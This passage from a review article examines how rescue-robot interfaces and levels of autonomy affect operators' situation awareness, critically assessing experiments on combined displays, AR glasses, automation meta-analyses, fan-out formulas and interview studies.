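*x* = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the sensors' typical errors. If both errors are 10 centimetres, the result is 100 centimetres, where there is nothing at all. The formula for the typical error of the combined reading is

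σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

which gives about 7 centimetres. It does not depend on how far apart the readings are, so the display would present the false distance as more precise than either original.

Using the nearer of the two readings would avoid this collision. But if the sonar jammed at 20 centimetres, this rule would show a permanent obstacle behind the robot, and the operator might waste time looking for a way round it. Checking whether the sensors agree is a better safeguard. With typical errors of 10 centimetres, the two readings should usually differ by about 14 centimetres, and here they differ by 160. The interface can show one combined distance while the readings agree, and show both and flag the conflict when they don't. The designer therefore has to keep the separate readings available, despite the general advice to show less on the screen.

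Giving operators more indicators conflicts with reducing their cognitive load. An operator trying to free a stuck robot needs to know its traction, tilt, camera direction, tread contact and battery charge, but an operator driving one across a flat floor needs few of these readings. Goal-directed task analysis can help designers set priorities by showing which decision each reading supports. It will not settle every choice, because hiding the tilt reading on flat ground also hides the gradual change that would have warned the operator of a slope.

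Design goals can conflict. If a robot has only one movable camera, using it to inspect the robot takes it away from viewing the surroundings. Helping operators choose a level of autonomy requires several levels to choose from, but Endsley and Jones recommend few modes. An interface with three clearly different modes may therefore serve an operator better than one with ten modes and a system that recommends which to use, though this prediction needs to be tested in an experiment.

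### Applying the guidelines to robots with more autonomy

The five guidelines came from runs by three teams that all drove their robots by remote control, so applying the guidelines to a robot that chooses its own route means inferring that they still hold.

Some of the guidelines probably apply to autonomous robots too. A supervisor who takes over an autonomous robot under a slab will need to know its tilt and camera direction as much as a driver would. But none of the five guidelines requires the interface to show what the robot intends to do or why. If an autonomous robot stops while backing out, its supervisor has to tell whether it is stuck, waiting for a better position estimate, or avoiding an obstacle that is not there. Showing wheel contact and a rear view would help the supervisor rule out that the robot is stuck, but not choose between the other two explanations.

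Scholtz pointed to part of this need in 2002. A robot builds a model of the world from its sensors, and the model may be wrong. People need to see the model to understand the robot's decisions. Later research on agent transparency developed this idea into schemes for what a robot should disclose. Scholtz's evaluation methods did not yet cover a robot that notices it needs help and asks for it. With such a robot, designers must also make sure the supervisor sees and understands the request.

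Later competition studies added evidence, though not always about more autonomous robots. *Rescuing Interfaces*, by Yanco and Drury, draws on three years of observations at the AAAI rescue competition to suggest improvements for rescue robots and for remote robot operation generally. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017) provides more direct evidence on autonomy. It compares interaction methods and performance for 20 of the 23 teams that used semiautonomous humanoid robots for disaster tasks over degraded communications. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the work well between operator and robot, and when they had several combined sensor displays with adjustable viewpoints.

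This result supports combining sensor data for robots that do more than follow a joystick. It also suggests offering more than one combined view, which fits the concern that combining data can hide conflicting readings. However, as at Padova, the teams differed in more than their displays, so the study cannot show how much the displays contributed.

### Whether current practice follows the guidance

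Developers still build many interfaces around what their robots can do. Fabian and von Stryk (2023), whose open-source interface a team used at that year's RoboCup Rescue competition, observe that developers often create interfaces to test and demonstrate new features, with less attention to what end users need. A goal-directed analysis would start with those needs.

Buyers could push developers towards those needs. The US Department of Homeland Security's SAVER programme tests equipment for emergency services. In August 2025, responders from six states spent four days using three commercial robots at a laboratory site in New Jersey. The department's own account, reprinted as FireRescue1's *Inside look*, describes a simulated chemical spill, a search of a rubble pile, and a medical emergency in a building with stairs. Boston Dynamics' Spot and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 walk on four legs,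 and Teledyne FLIR's PackBot 525 runs on tracks. In the medical exercise, the responders used semi-autonomous functions as well as remote control.

The responders assessed each robot on 20 criteria for capability, usability and deployability, including the user interface, battery life, manoeuvrability and arm strength. *Assessing Equipment for First Responders* (2026), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which helped to run the tests, also lists ease of setup and video quality. The team had surveyed 22 products and asked responders what mattered to them before it took three robots into the field.

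The department's report on the assessment gave PackBot the highest overall score and the highest marks in all three categories, according to Teledyne FLIR Defense's *PackBot is Top Dog in DHS SAVER Study*. The company has an interest in the result. It says operators found the image quality better than they expected, and that they used a second PackBot to recover one that had overturned and become stuck in the rubble. People had to go in to recover the competing robots.

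These scores help a fire department choose between robots, but, like other ratings by operators, they are weak evidence about awareness. Rescuing an overturned robot with another robot keeps people out of danger but does not show whether the overturned robot's operator could see that it was about to tip. To check the guidance, the assessors would need to measure operators' awareness during the exercises. They could also record whether each interface meets the five guidelines, which would take much less time.

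Standards for rescue robots concentrate on performance too. *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Messina, Jacoff, Scholtz and colleagues, 2005) set out early requirements for the Department of Homeland Security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since led work on a set of tests published by the standards body ASTM International. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, the set includes more than 50 tests for remotely operated ground, aerial and maritime systems.

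One of these standards, ASTM E2853, belongs to a group of tests of human-system interaction. According to the summary from DIN Media, a publisher of standards, the test measures how well a robot can move through complex terrain and search for objects to inspect. It assumes that a remote operator normally controls everything, so the robot typically needs a camera and the operator needs a display. Each community of users sets its own threshold for acceptable performance.

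This approach lets developers try new displays without committee approval, and a poor interface should usually lower the score. However, a skilled operator can compensate for a missing camera indicator during a test but still forget the camera's direction on a long night shift. Rescue teams may also go months without using a robot, so a test with expert operators could overestimate how well a display would work for them.

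Competition rules now give more weight to autonomy. The 2025 RoboCup rules encourage autonomous driving through complex terrain, with the operator's hands off the interface, and assistance that centres a robot between obstacles or adjusts its flippers to keep them in contact with the ground. Each trial allows 20 minutes of operation, long enough for a capable robot to demonstrate that it can repeat a task reliably. But a robot could complete every repetition while its operator had no idea what it was doing, so teams that want to know whether their interface works would have to stop a run and ask the operator what the robot is doing.

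## Displays that have been tested

A display can make a robot easier to steer without improving its operator's understanding of the situation, yet researchers often judge displays by timing runs and counting collisions.

### One scene instead of several windows

Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, replaced separate video and map windows with a single three-dimensional scene.

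The robot builds a map with a laser range finder as it moves. Software lays the map on the floor of a virtual scene and raises the obstacles so that they look like walls. A scale model of the robot stands at the robot's measured position, facing the same way. The operator sees the model from a little above and behind, along with part of the map behind the robot. Live video appears on a panel near the model. If the operator turns the camera left, the panel swings round to the model's left side. The panel's position would remind an operator who forgot about turning the camera, as one did at the 2002 rescue competition.

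Nielsen and colleagues ran a series of experiments comparing this scene to separate windows. In the results below, the scene's figure comes first. Collision counts are totals for the set route and averages per person for the other tasks.

| Task | Participants | Time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated robot | 32 | 212 s against 249 s | 30 against 237 |
| Follow a set route, real robot | 8 | 270 s against 553 s | 6 against 83 |
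| Map an unknown room, simulated robot | 60 | 178 s against 272 s | 5.1 against 14.9 |
| Look for flags down side corridors, fixed camera, simulated robot | 88 | 181 s against 249 s | 4.1 against 11.1 |
| Look for flags down side corridors, movable camera, simulated robot | 88 | 157 s against 250 s | 0.6 against 6.0 |
| Search a cave for six minutes, simulated robot | 18 | Fixed | 4.8 against 8.6 |

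The mapping figures cover only people who finished. With the combined scene, 9 of 30 participants got the robot stuck and failed, compared with 17 of 30 using separate windows. If the weaker drivers got stuck, the table understates the benefit of the combined scene.

In the flag search, people who had separate windows and a movable camera stopped at each junction, looked sideways, and centred the camera again before driving on. They finished no faster than people with a fixed camera. With the combined scene, people generally kept moving while they looked, and did not always centre the camera afterwards.

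In another experiment, participants drove through mazes with video alone, a map alone, or both. When the video and map were in separate windows, participants in simulation were faster with the map alone than with both, and adding the map to the video saved no time with a real robot. When one scene combined the video and map, adding video did no harm in simulation, and using both gave the best results with the real robot. Nielsen and colleagues hypothesize that video and map "compete" for attention when they are in separate windows, but they did not track where people looked.

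Operators using the combined scene with a half-second delay took about as long as operators using separate windows with no delay. But the combined scene's advantage shrank as the delay grew, from 84% fewer collisions with no delay to 27% fewer with a one-second delay.

The weakest results came from a search with a real robot. In the simulated cave, participants identified an average of 21.1 places with the combined scene and 18.1 with separate windows. When the same 18 people searched a university building for objects among piles of foam and cardboard, the number they found and the time they took did not differ significantly between the two displays. The combined scene only helped them identify each object faster, in 40.0 seconds rather than 44.5. The real robot slowed down near obstacles and would not drive into them, which may have removed much of the scene's advantage. The scene also doesn't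 make a half-hidden object easier to spot in the video.

Nielsen and colleagues explain the scene's success with three principles:

- Show all the information in a common frame of reference, so that the operator does not have to rotate one view mentally to match another.
- Make the screen respond to commands as the operator expects. On a map with north at the top, a robot heading south moves down the screen when the operator pushes the joystick forward. In the combined scene it always moves forward.
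- Let the operator adjust the viewpoint, because a view close to the robot suits driving and a higher one suits planning a route.

The researchers did not ask operators what they knew in any of these experiments. The best indirect evidence comes from the mapping task, in which people using the combined scene kept the robot an average of 0.85 metres from the nearest obstacle, compared with 0.74 metres for the others. Nielsen and colleagues take this as a strong indication that operators knew where the robot was in relation to the walls. That is plausible, but the second principle suggests that people may have known equally well where the walls were and found it easier to steer away from them.

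The laser also scans only a horizontal plane a few inches above the ground, so the results apply mainly to level floors indoors. On rubble, such a map could show open space where a slab hangs too low for the robot to pass under.

### Adding a local map to video

In *Evolving Interface Design for Robot Search Tasks*, Holly Yanco and colleagues (2007) compared a display from the Idaho National Laboratory that emphasised a three-dimensional map with one from the University of Massachusetts Lowell that emphasised video. Participants wanted elements of both. The Lowell team kept its emphasis on video and added a map of the area immediately around the robot. A follow-up experiment suggested that people using the new version had fewer collisions and spent less time on the task. These improvements were in driving, so they support the local map as a navigation aid but don't establish what operators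 understood.

### Putting a robot's status on its icon

RoboFlag is a game of capture-the-flag in which the operator chooses plays, such as guarding a position or chasing an opponent, and the robots carry them out on their own. In the original display, the buttons for the plays were in no particular order, and information about each robot was at the bottom of the screen, away from the action.

In *Enhancing RoboFlag Users’ Situational Awareness*, Shankar, Jin and colleagues tested two new versions of the RoboFlag interface on 24 people. Interface One grouped the plays into attack, defence and general commands, and hid settings not needed during a game. Interface Two kept these changes and moved information onto the robots' icons. An icon's shape showed the type of play, and its colour changed from green to orange to red as fuel ran low.

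After each game, participants filled in a SART questionnaire, which combines ratings of understanding, attentional demand and attentional supply.

| Average rating | Original | Interface One | Interface Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 2.67 | 5.46 | 5.58 |
| Demand | 5.21 | 3.75 | 3.50 |
| Supply | 3.25 | 5.13 | 5.46 |
| Calculated awareness | 0.71 | 6.83 | 7.54 |

Both new versions scored significantly higher than the original. However, everyone used the original first, in a ten-minute training game, and only the order of the two new versions varied, so part of the increase may come from learning to play. The new versions' scores did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that the changes designed specifically for awareness added anything to ordinary tidying up of the display. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment was too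 small to separate the two effects.

The scores also depend heavily on attention. Calculated awareness rose by 6.83 points from the original display to Interface Two, but only 2.91 of those points came from understanding, and the other 3.92 came from lower demand and higher supply. Shankar and colleagues did not record game scores or check whether players knew which robots were short of fuel. Asking players about fuel during a freeze would have tested the coloured icons more directly than the questionnaire did.

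### A control unit for firefighters

The European project NIFTi tried several kinds of display together at staged accidents. *Establishing Human Situation Awareness Using a Multi-Modal Operator Control Unit*, by Larochelle, Kruijff and colleagues, describes a touchscreen that showed video from two cameras, a map viewable from any angle, and the robot's current plan. The operator could steer with an on-screen control, tap a destination or say "move forward". The robot's level of autonomy changed with the kind of command, so the operator never had to select a mode.

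In January 2011, three firefighters used the unit to explore a mock tunnel accident in a garage in Dortmund. The researchers had placed 15 things for them to find: three cars, a motorcycle, five dummies, three containers and three danger signs. Technical problems cut two of the runs short. The firefighters found 5 things in 10 minutes, 8 in 13 minutes and 11 in 15 minutes.

The firefighters sketched maps during the runs and placed most objects within a metre of their true positions, although one firefighter misplaced a car. When asked whether they had a good idea of the environment, they gave modest ratings of 4, 5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

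However, a sketch shows only what its author has noticed. All three firefighters found every car, but two of them found only one of the five dummies, and the third found two. The cameras were 50 centimetres above the ground, too low for a good view through car windows. A firefighter could therefore place a car accurately on the map without knowing that someone was inside it.

The firefighters also spent much of their time driving, because the robot's path planner worked poorly in the clutter and they had to steer by hand. The robot was moving for 47% to 62% of each run. Larochelle and colleagues estimate that driving and looking for ways through left the firefighters only two to five minutes to observe the scene itself.

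The trial had no comparison display, so it cannot show which part of the unit helped. The map is an obvious candidate, but the firefighter in the 13-minute run placed most objects well even though the laser failed and the robot's stored map covers only the last six minutes.

Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe the project's expanded trials in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*. In July 2011, teams with members beside the robots and others at a remote post explored several sites, including a residential building. Much of their radio traffic was about what they had seen and where. When stress was high and the team had no strict protocol, people received orders from several colleagues at once and shared their awareness poorly, problems that better screens at the remote post would not fix.

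By December, the team had added a scale model of the robot to the map and given the robot more autonomy, hoping to free the operator to look around. Operators had 40 minutes to explore a real tunnel filled with smoke, debris and wrecked vehicles. They could speak to the robot, although a person was secretly standing in for the speech recogniser. All of them began by letting the robot drive itself but took back control about five metres into the tunnel, where the route became harder and there was more to see. The added autonomy therefore did not save the time that its designers had expected. Kruijff and colleagues suspect that operators lost trust in the robot because it was slow and sometimes failed without explaining why.

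### Describing the scene as well as showing it

A display can also interpret sensor data for the operator. For example, if a camera shows a bag and a coat on the ground, the interface could add that a person may be nearby. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, tested this with three indicators, which used scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity, radiation, and interference with the laser the robot used for navigation. A warning sounded when a score rose.

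The researchers recruited 16 people and analysed data from 14. Each participant completed two five-minute missions, one with the indicators and one without. The goal was to look for victims and bring the robot to an end point. The robot could follow a set route by itself, or the participant could drive it. During the missions, participants also had to judge whether pairs of shapes were identical or mirror images, which kept them from watching the robot constantly.

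With the indicators, participants switched the robot's level of autonomy sooner after the situation changed (p = 0.040, r = 0.570). They also reported lower workload (p = 0.007, r = 0.724) and more trust in their own awareness (p = 0.031, r = 0.577). Here r measures effect size, and values above 0.5 are conventionally considered large. The number of victims found, the number of missions completed and performance on the shapes did not differ significantly.

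These results are tentative, as the word "exploratory" in the title suggests. Ruan and colleagues made 12 comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. A strict correction would require p below about 0.004 (0.05/12), and none of the results meets that threshold. The two conditions also used different arena layouts. Six participants thought the layout used without indicators was harder, three thought the other was harder, and five saw no difference.

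The faster reactions are hard to attribute to understanding. Participants had been advised to take manual control when the situation changed, and the warning sound signaled the change, so a plain alarm with no description of the scene might have worked as well. Some waited for the three-second sound to finish before they acted. The researchers also did not check whether participants' trust in their own awareness was justified.

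### Augmented reality glasses against a phone

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, published by Zhehan Qu, Christian Fronk and colleagues in September 2026, reports a more direct test. The researchers used SAGAT, which freezes the task to question people, and asked about both the robot and its surroundings. They gave both groups the same information, so any difference would come from how the display presented it.

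Thirty people took part, 15 with augmented reality glasses and 15 with a phone. They worked in the same room as the robot, but tables and stacked boxes often hid it from them. The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, walked ahead and scanned tables to find the ones that needed attention. Participants went to each table it found and solved a word puzzle there. A researcher actually drove the robot along a fixed route, so every participant faced the same events.

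The phone showed a map with the participant's position, the robot, its planned path for the next 4.5 metres, and the route to the next table. The glasses showed a small version of that map at the lower right and drew the information onto the room. A red sphere hovered over the robot and remained visible through obstacles, red arrows on the floor marked its path, and a dashed blue line led to the next table. The phone group wore the same glasses, which tracked their eyes and blocked their view while they answered the questions.

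The researchers froze the task three times: when a remote-control car crossed the participant's path, when a low obstacle lay ahead, and when a person walked into the area. Each time, participants answered six questions, one about the robot and one about the surroundings at each of Endsley's three levels. For example, they had to say where the robot was, whether it was getting closer, and whether it could hit them if they stood still.

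The glasses helped people perceive the robot. At the first freeze, 13 of 15 people with glasses knew where it was, compared with 7 of 15 with phones (p = 0.02). A model of all the answers estimates the effect as a change in the odds of being right, where a coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^β. For perception of the robot, β was 1.43, so the glasses multiplied the odds by about 4.2. For projection the estimate is

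e^(1.43 − 1.78) = e^(−0.35) ≈ 0.7,

which means that people with glasses had slightly lower odds of predicting correctly what the robot would do. The researchers found no reliable benefit for comprehension or projection.

The evidence for the perception result is fairly weak. In the model of robot questions alone, the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065). In a model that also included questions about the surroundings, the glasses helped significantly more with the robot than with the surroundings (β = 1.70, p = 0.028). Of the three perception questions about the robot, only the one asked at the first freeze showed a clear difference. The researchers think that the second question was too easy and that people could hear the robot nearby at the third freeze.

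Awareness of the surroundings did not differ significantly between the groups at any level or on any of the nine questions. With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but eye-tracking data from 28 participants may explain why no large difference appeared.

| Share of fixation time | Glasses | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Small map or phone screen | 35.0% | 64.7% |
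| Graphics drawn onto the room | 28.3% | None |
| Physical surroundings | 29.8% | 29.4% |

The glasses reduced the share of time people spent looking at a map by about 30 percentage points, but people spent nearly all of the time saved looking at the graphics drawn onto the room, and they looked at the room itself no more than the phone group did. They agreed somewhat less strongly than the phone group that the interface drew their attention away from the real environment (3.6 against 4.33 out of 5, p = 0.050), but their answers about that environment were no better.

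People with glasses also moved their eyes faster between points, and those who did so were more likely to know where the robot was. At the first freeze, the glasses raised the estimated chance of a correct answer by 0.428, of which only 0.138, about a third, came from faster eye movements. The confidence interval for this part runs from 0.003 to 0.382, so it could be close to zero. These results are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that faster eye movements fully explain the benefit.

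The researchers recommend using fewer graphics, such as signs at important turns instead of a continuous line on the floor. They also expect people to learn to follow the graphics from the corner of their eye. This experiment provides no evidence for either idea, and six of the 15 people who wore the glasses had never used such a device before.

### What displays improve, and what they take attention from

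The clearest gains are in perceiving where things are. People with glasses could locate the robot, and the firefighters in Dortmund could place most of what they had found. The driving results from Nielsen and colleagues' combined scene fit this pattern, since an operator who can see where the walls are is less likely to hit them.

There is much less evidence for comprehension and projection, partly because few of the tests measured them. The coloured icons in RoboFlag and the scene descriptions were both meant to help operators understand what was happening, but the researchers relied on ratings and reaction times. The comparison of glasses and phones did measure projection, but both groups could see the robot's planned path, so it shows that drawing the path on the floor was no better than drawing it on a map, but not whether seeing the path helps. Experiments on transparency address that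 question by showing only some operators a robot's plans or reasons.

When people attend to one part of a display, they usually attend less to something else. People using the phone watched a map, while those wearing the glasses looked at graphics about the robot and the route. The firefighters spent time driving that they could have spent searching. In each case, people had less attention for things not marked on the screen, such as a dummy in a car or a person walking into the room. A display that improves awareness of the robot may therefore do little for the search, or even harm it if the graphics cover a hazard or draw attention away from it.

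Designers can check for this by including SAGAT questions about things the display does not show, such as a victim the robot has just passed.

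## How autonomy changes the awareness an operator needs

Giving a robot more autonomy frees its operator to attend to other things but also creates the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators who are out of the loop have difficulty detecting that a system has failed and understanding what state it is in, according to Endsley's slides for a talk in 2000.

Suppose a robot is searching an office building, choosing its own route from room to room while its operator studies the video for victims. In the eleventh room, its wheels slip on wet tiles and its position estimate drifts. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, then work out where the robot actually is and which door it came through. An operator who had been steering would probably already know both.

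In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris describe three ways automation may cause operators to lose situation awareness. Operators may become less vigilant, they may process information passively, and the feedback they receive may change.

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. After ten uneventful rooms, the operator may stop checking the robot's position.

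Watching is also more passive than deciding. An operator who chooses the next room has to compare the doors, remember which rooms are finished and think about the way back. When the robot chooses, the operator can follow its movements without doing any of this.

Automation also changes the feedback operators receive. A driver who pushes the joystick and sees no movement learns at once that the wheels are slipping. If software corrects small slips, the operator may see nothing unusual until the corrections stop working. Endsley's slides include the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 150 knots is only about 880 feet per minute.

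An alarm can compensate for a lapse in vigilance, but it does little to counter passive processing. The operator may respond immediately and still not know how the robot got where it is.

### What experiments on automation found

Endsley and Kiris studied a navigation task partly or fully automated by an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. When the system failed, poor awareness was associated with slow decisions. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. Participants had no second task, so competing work does not explain the result, but their attention may still have lapsed.

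Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, tested 30 people with several ways of dividing a task between human and computer. People recovered worse from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of conditions. Without ties,

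τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher and D is the number in which it scored lower. Three conditions make three pairs, so if two pairs rise and one falls, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
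| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but harm recovery from failure. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the level of automation correlated negatively with both recovery and situation awareness (τ = −0.84 for each).

The average for awareness is less certain than the averages for performance. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, including Endsley and Kaber's. The average was only just significant (p = 0.049) in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.10. Onnasch and colleagues also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of poor awareness, so their result could be criticized as circular, as situation awareness in general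 has been.

Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest declines where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ for recovery was −0.90. The robot in the office building would cross it if its software went from marking unsearched rooms on a map to picking the next room. However, the results for individual experiments indicate that only two of the six in this group measured recovery, and in one of those two, awareness did not change with automation. Designers have reason to be careful about crossing this boundary, but the evidence that it matters is thin.

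Experiments like these may also transfer poorly to real work. Fourteen of the 18 used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. On that view, a rescue team should test its own robot under its own conditions before choosing a level of autonomy.

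### What happens to the attention that autonomy frees

Li, Wickens and colleagues varied the automation of a simulated robotic arm, both in routine work and when something went wrong. Of the experiments in the meta-analysis, theirs most consistently showed better routine performance, lower workload and lower awareness as automation increased. For awareness, τ was −1, which means that awareness fell with every increase in automation, though not necessarily by much.

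How a robot presents its autonomy matters as well as how much it has. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) reports that Roy and colleagues found that this presentation affects a remote operator's situation awareness. For example, two robots with identical software could reach a junction where one turns left without comment, while the other proposes turning left and waits a few seconds for an objection. The second robot gives its operator a reason to look at the junction, but it also interrupts the operator and delays the turn.

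Losing some awareness of the robot may be worthwhile if the operator gains awareness of everything else. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Joyner in which participants found and fired at targets, operated a ground robot and answered messages from a gun crew. Participants performed worse when they had too many complex tasks at once. When the robot was partly autonomous, they could concentrate on the harder tasks and step in only when necessary. In an experiment by Crandall, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. With the more autonomous of two driving schemes, they did far more arithmetic and drove slightly better.

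Mental arithmetic stands in for useful work, and doing more of it does not show that operators understood their mission better. A direct test would score operators' awareness of the robot and of the search separately, because a supervisor might know better which rooms still need searching, while someone who had been driving the robot might be better able to free it when it gets stuck.

Operators do not always use the freed attention, as the NIFTi team found when firefighters took back control of their robot five metres into a tunnel. They may also turn it to something unrelated to the mission. Research on drivers is mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often once the automation was on, and some found that workload stayed close to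 that of manual driving.

### Supervising several robots

An operator can also give the freed attention to more robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich propose a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle.

Neglect tolerance, NT, is how long a robot can go without attention before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort, IE, is what the operator must put into each intervention, and the simplest way to express it is as time. Robot attention demand, RAD, is the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

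RAD = IE / (IE + NT).

Fan-out, FO, is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively:

FO = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE.

Suppose a search robot works well for 100 seconds on its own and then needs 25 seconds of guidance. Its attention demand is 25/125, or 0.2, and the fan-out is 5. The operator can give 25 seconds to each of five robots and return to the first just as its 100 seconds run out.

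This calculation is too optimistic if the 25 seconds come from a trial with a single robot that the operator watched throughout. An operator who returns after attending to four other robots must first remember or find out where this robot is, what it was doing and what lies beside and behind it. Olsen and Goodrich call this context acquisition. They count it as part of interaction effort and suspect that it limits fan-out more than anything else, no matter how capable the robots are.

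If context acquisition takes 15 seconds, each visit lasts 40 seconds and fan-out falls to 140/40, or 3.5. An operator with five robots would return to each one after 160 seconds, a minute after the robot stopped being effective.

Making the robots more autonomous raises fan-out less than the formula suggests. Doubling neglect tolerance to 200 seconds would raise fan-out to 240/40, or 6, if nothing else changed. But the operator would be away from each robot for longer and have more robots to tell apart. If context acquisition rose from 15 seconds to 40, each visit would take 65 seconds and fan-out would be 265/65, or about 4.

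Researchers can measure the cost of switching indirectly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving an operator more robots than anyone could manage, and counting at intervals how many are working effectively. Rearranging the formula gives

IE = NT / (FO − 1).

If an average of 3.5 robots are active and neglect tolerance is 100 seconds, interaction effort is 100/(3.5 − 1), or 40 seconds. That is 15 seconds more than the 25 measured with one robot, and the increase is the extra effort of working with several. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood similarly calculate interaction effort from measured fan-out and the time a robot stays active.

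The number of active robots is a poor measure of what the operator knows. A robot driving into a dead end counts as active, and Olsen and Goodrich report that users often noticed such problems and stepped in before the robot detected them. Neglect tolerance also depends on trust, because people interrupt a robot sooner if they doubt it. Slowing a robot down raises its neglect tolerance but doesn't help it search more of the building.

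The formula uses averages, so it doesn't account for times when two robots need help at once. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses neglect tolerance to predict the largest team one person can manage, assuming the robots work independently. Two robots that meet in a narrow tunnel are not independent, because neither can proceed until the operator deals with both.

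Experimental estimates of how many vehicles one operator can manage vary with the job. Chen and colleagues report a study by Cummings and Guerlain in which performance held up with as many as 16 missiles per person, close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers handled well in other research. Estimates are lower in some studies of unmanned aircraft, and operators generally manage fewer vehicles when each needs more manual control.

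Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012), in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*, reviewed 53 publications for the Canadian defence department. They found that adding vehicles generally raised workload and lowered awareness, but affected performance inconsistently. The inconsistency may arise because some of the lost awareness concerned robots that were doing well and needed no help.

### How much awareness is enough

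Senaratne and colleagues argue in a 2025 interview study that operators don't need to know as much as possible at all times, contrary to a common assumption. They distinguish an operator's actual awareness from required awareness, which is what the operator needs to know at a given moment for the team to perform at its best. Required awareness is low while a capable robot crosses familiar ground and rises when the ground becomes difficult. Senaratne and colleagues draw it as a band because learning something slightly early or late often does no harm.

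The framework identifies five ways in which actual awareness can depart from what the moment requires.

| Gap | Meaning | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The operator never recognises that the robot needs help | A robot in autonomous mode drove onto a train track while the operator was attending to another one |
| Latency | The operator recognises it late | An operator was slow to guide two robots that were trying to pass each other in a narrow tunnel |
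| Inaccuracy | The operator believes something false | A worker thought a robot that was planning its next move had broken down, and disrupted its work |
| Incompleteness | The operator lacks part of the picture | A drone flew backwards, and its operator did not know why until seeing the scan afterwards |
| Excess | The operator knows more than the task requires, at a cost in effort | Nobody gave a specific example |

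The 16 people interviewed worked with robots in search and rescue, farming, mining, manufacturing, surgery and crafts. Eleven described delayed actions, nine missed actions and eleven faulty actions. In one faulty action, a robot was climbing a rocky slope slowly, for good reason, when its operators took over and forced it upwards. They could not judge the terrain from the screen, and their intervention made the robot roll over and break the drone on its back.

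All 16 interviewees agreed that the awareness an operator needs varies during a mission. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers explained situation awareness to them and then asked how the required level fluctuates, which assumes that it does. Fourteen of the 16 worked in robotics research or engineering, and none considered themselves a novice. Their examples are better evidence because they describe particular events and the reasons the interviewees gave for them.

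Most operators who discussed levels of autonomy said they needed to know less when the robot had more autonomy. But two operators whose system let either the operator or the robot change the level sometimes needed to know more, because they had to notice when the robot had changed it and judge whether the change was sensible. One of them said that when they disagreed with the robot, they had to "fight for control" by switching the level back and forth.

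Excess awareness is the part of the framework that most directly contradicts the idea that more awareness is better, and it has the least evidence. The interviews suggest how it could do harm. Some participants described operators who distrust a robot and watch it unnecessarily, losing track of the wider mission. Knowing more about that robot is harmful because attention is limited, so this objection would not apply if a display could convey the same information without taking up attention.

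### The robot that works until it fails

The awareness an operator needs is easiest to identify after the event. Suppose a robot searches the upper floor of a damaged building for 40 minutes without trouble, then drives onto a sagging section of floor and begins to slide. Under the framework, its operator needed to know very little for 40 minutes and then suddenly a great deal, including which way the robot had come and whether the floor had been sagging for some distance. To know this in time, the operator would have had to pay attention while the robot still seemed not to need it.

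An operator may be able to predict the change. Several interviewees said that people with an accurate mental model of a robot can tell where it will struggle. For example, an operator who knows that a robot's sensors detect walls well but not weak floors would start watching when it went upstairs.

The robot may also detect its own difficulty. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) propose metrics for robots that assess their own proficiency before, during or after a task. Such a robot could report that its wheels are slipping more than usual. But if it can't sense that a floor is weak, it can neither avoid the floor nor warn the operator about it, and it will report high confidence until it starts to slide.

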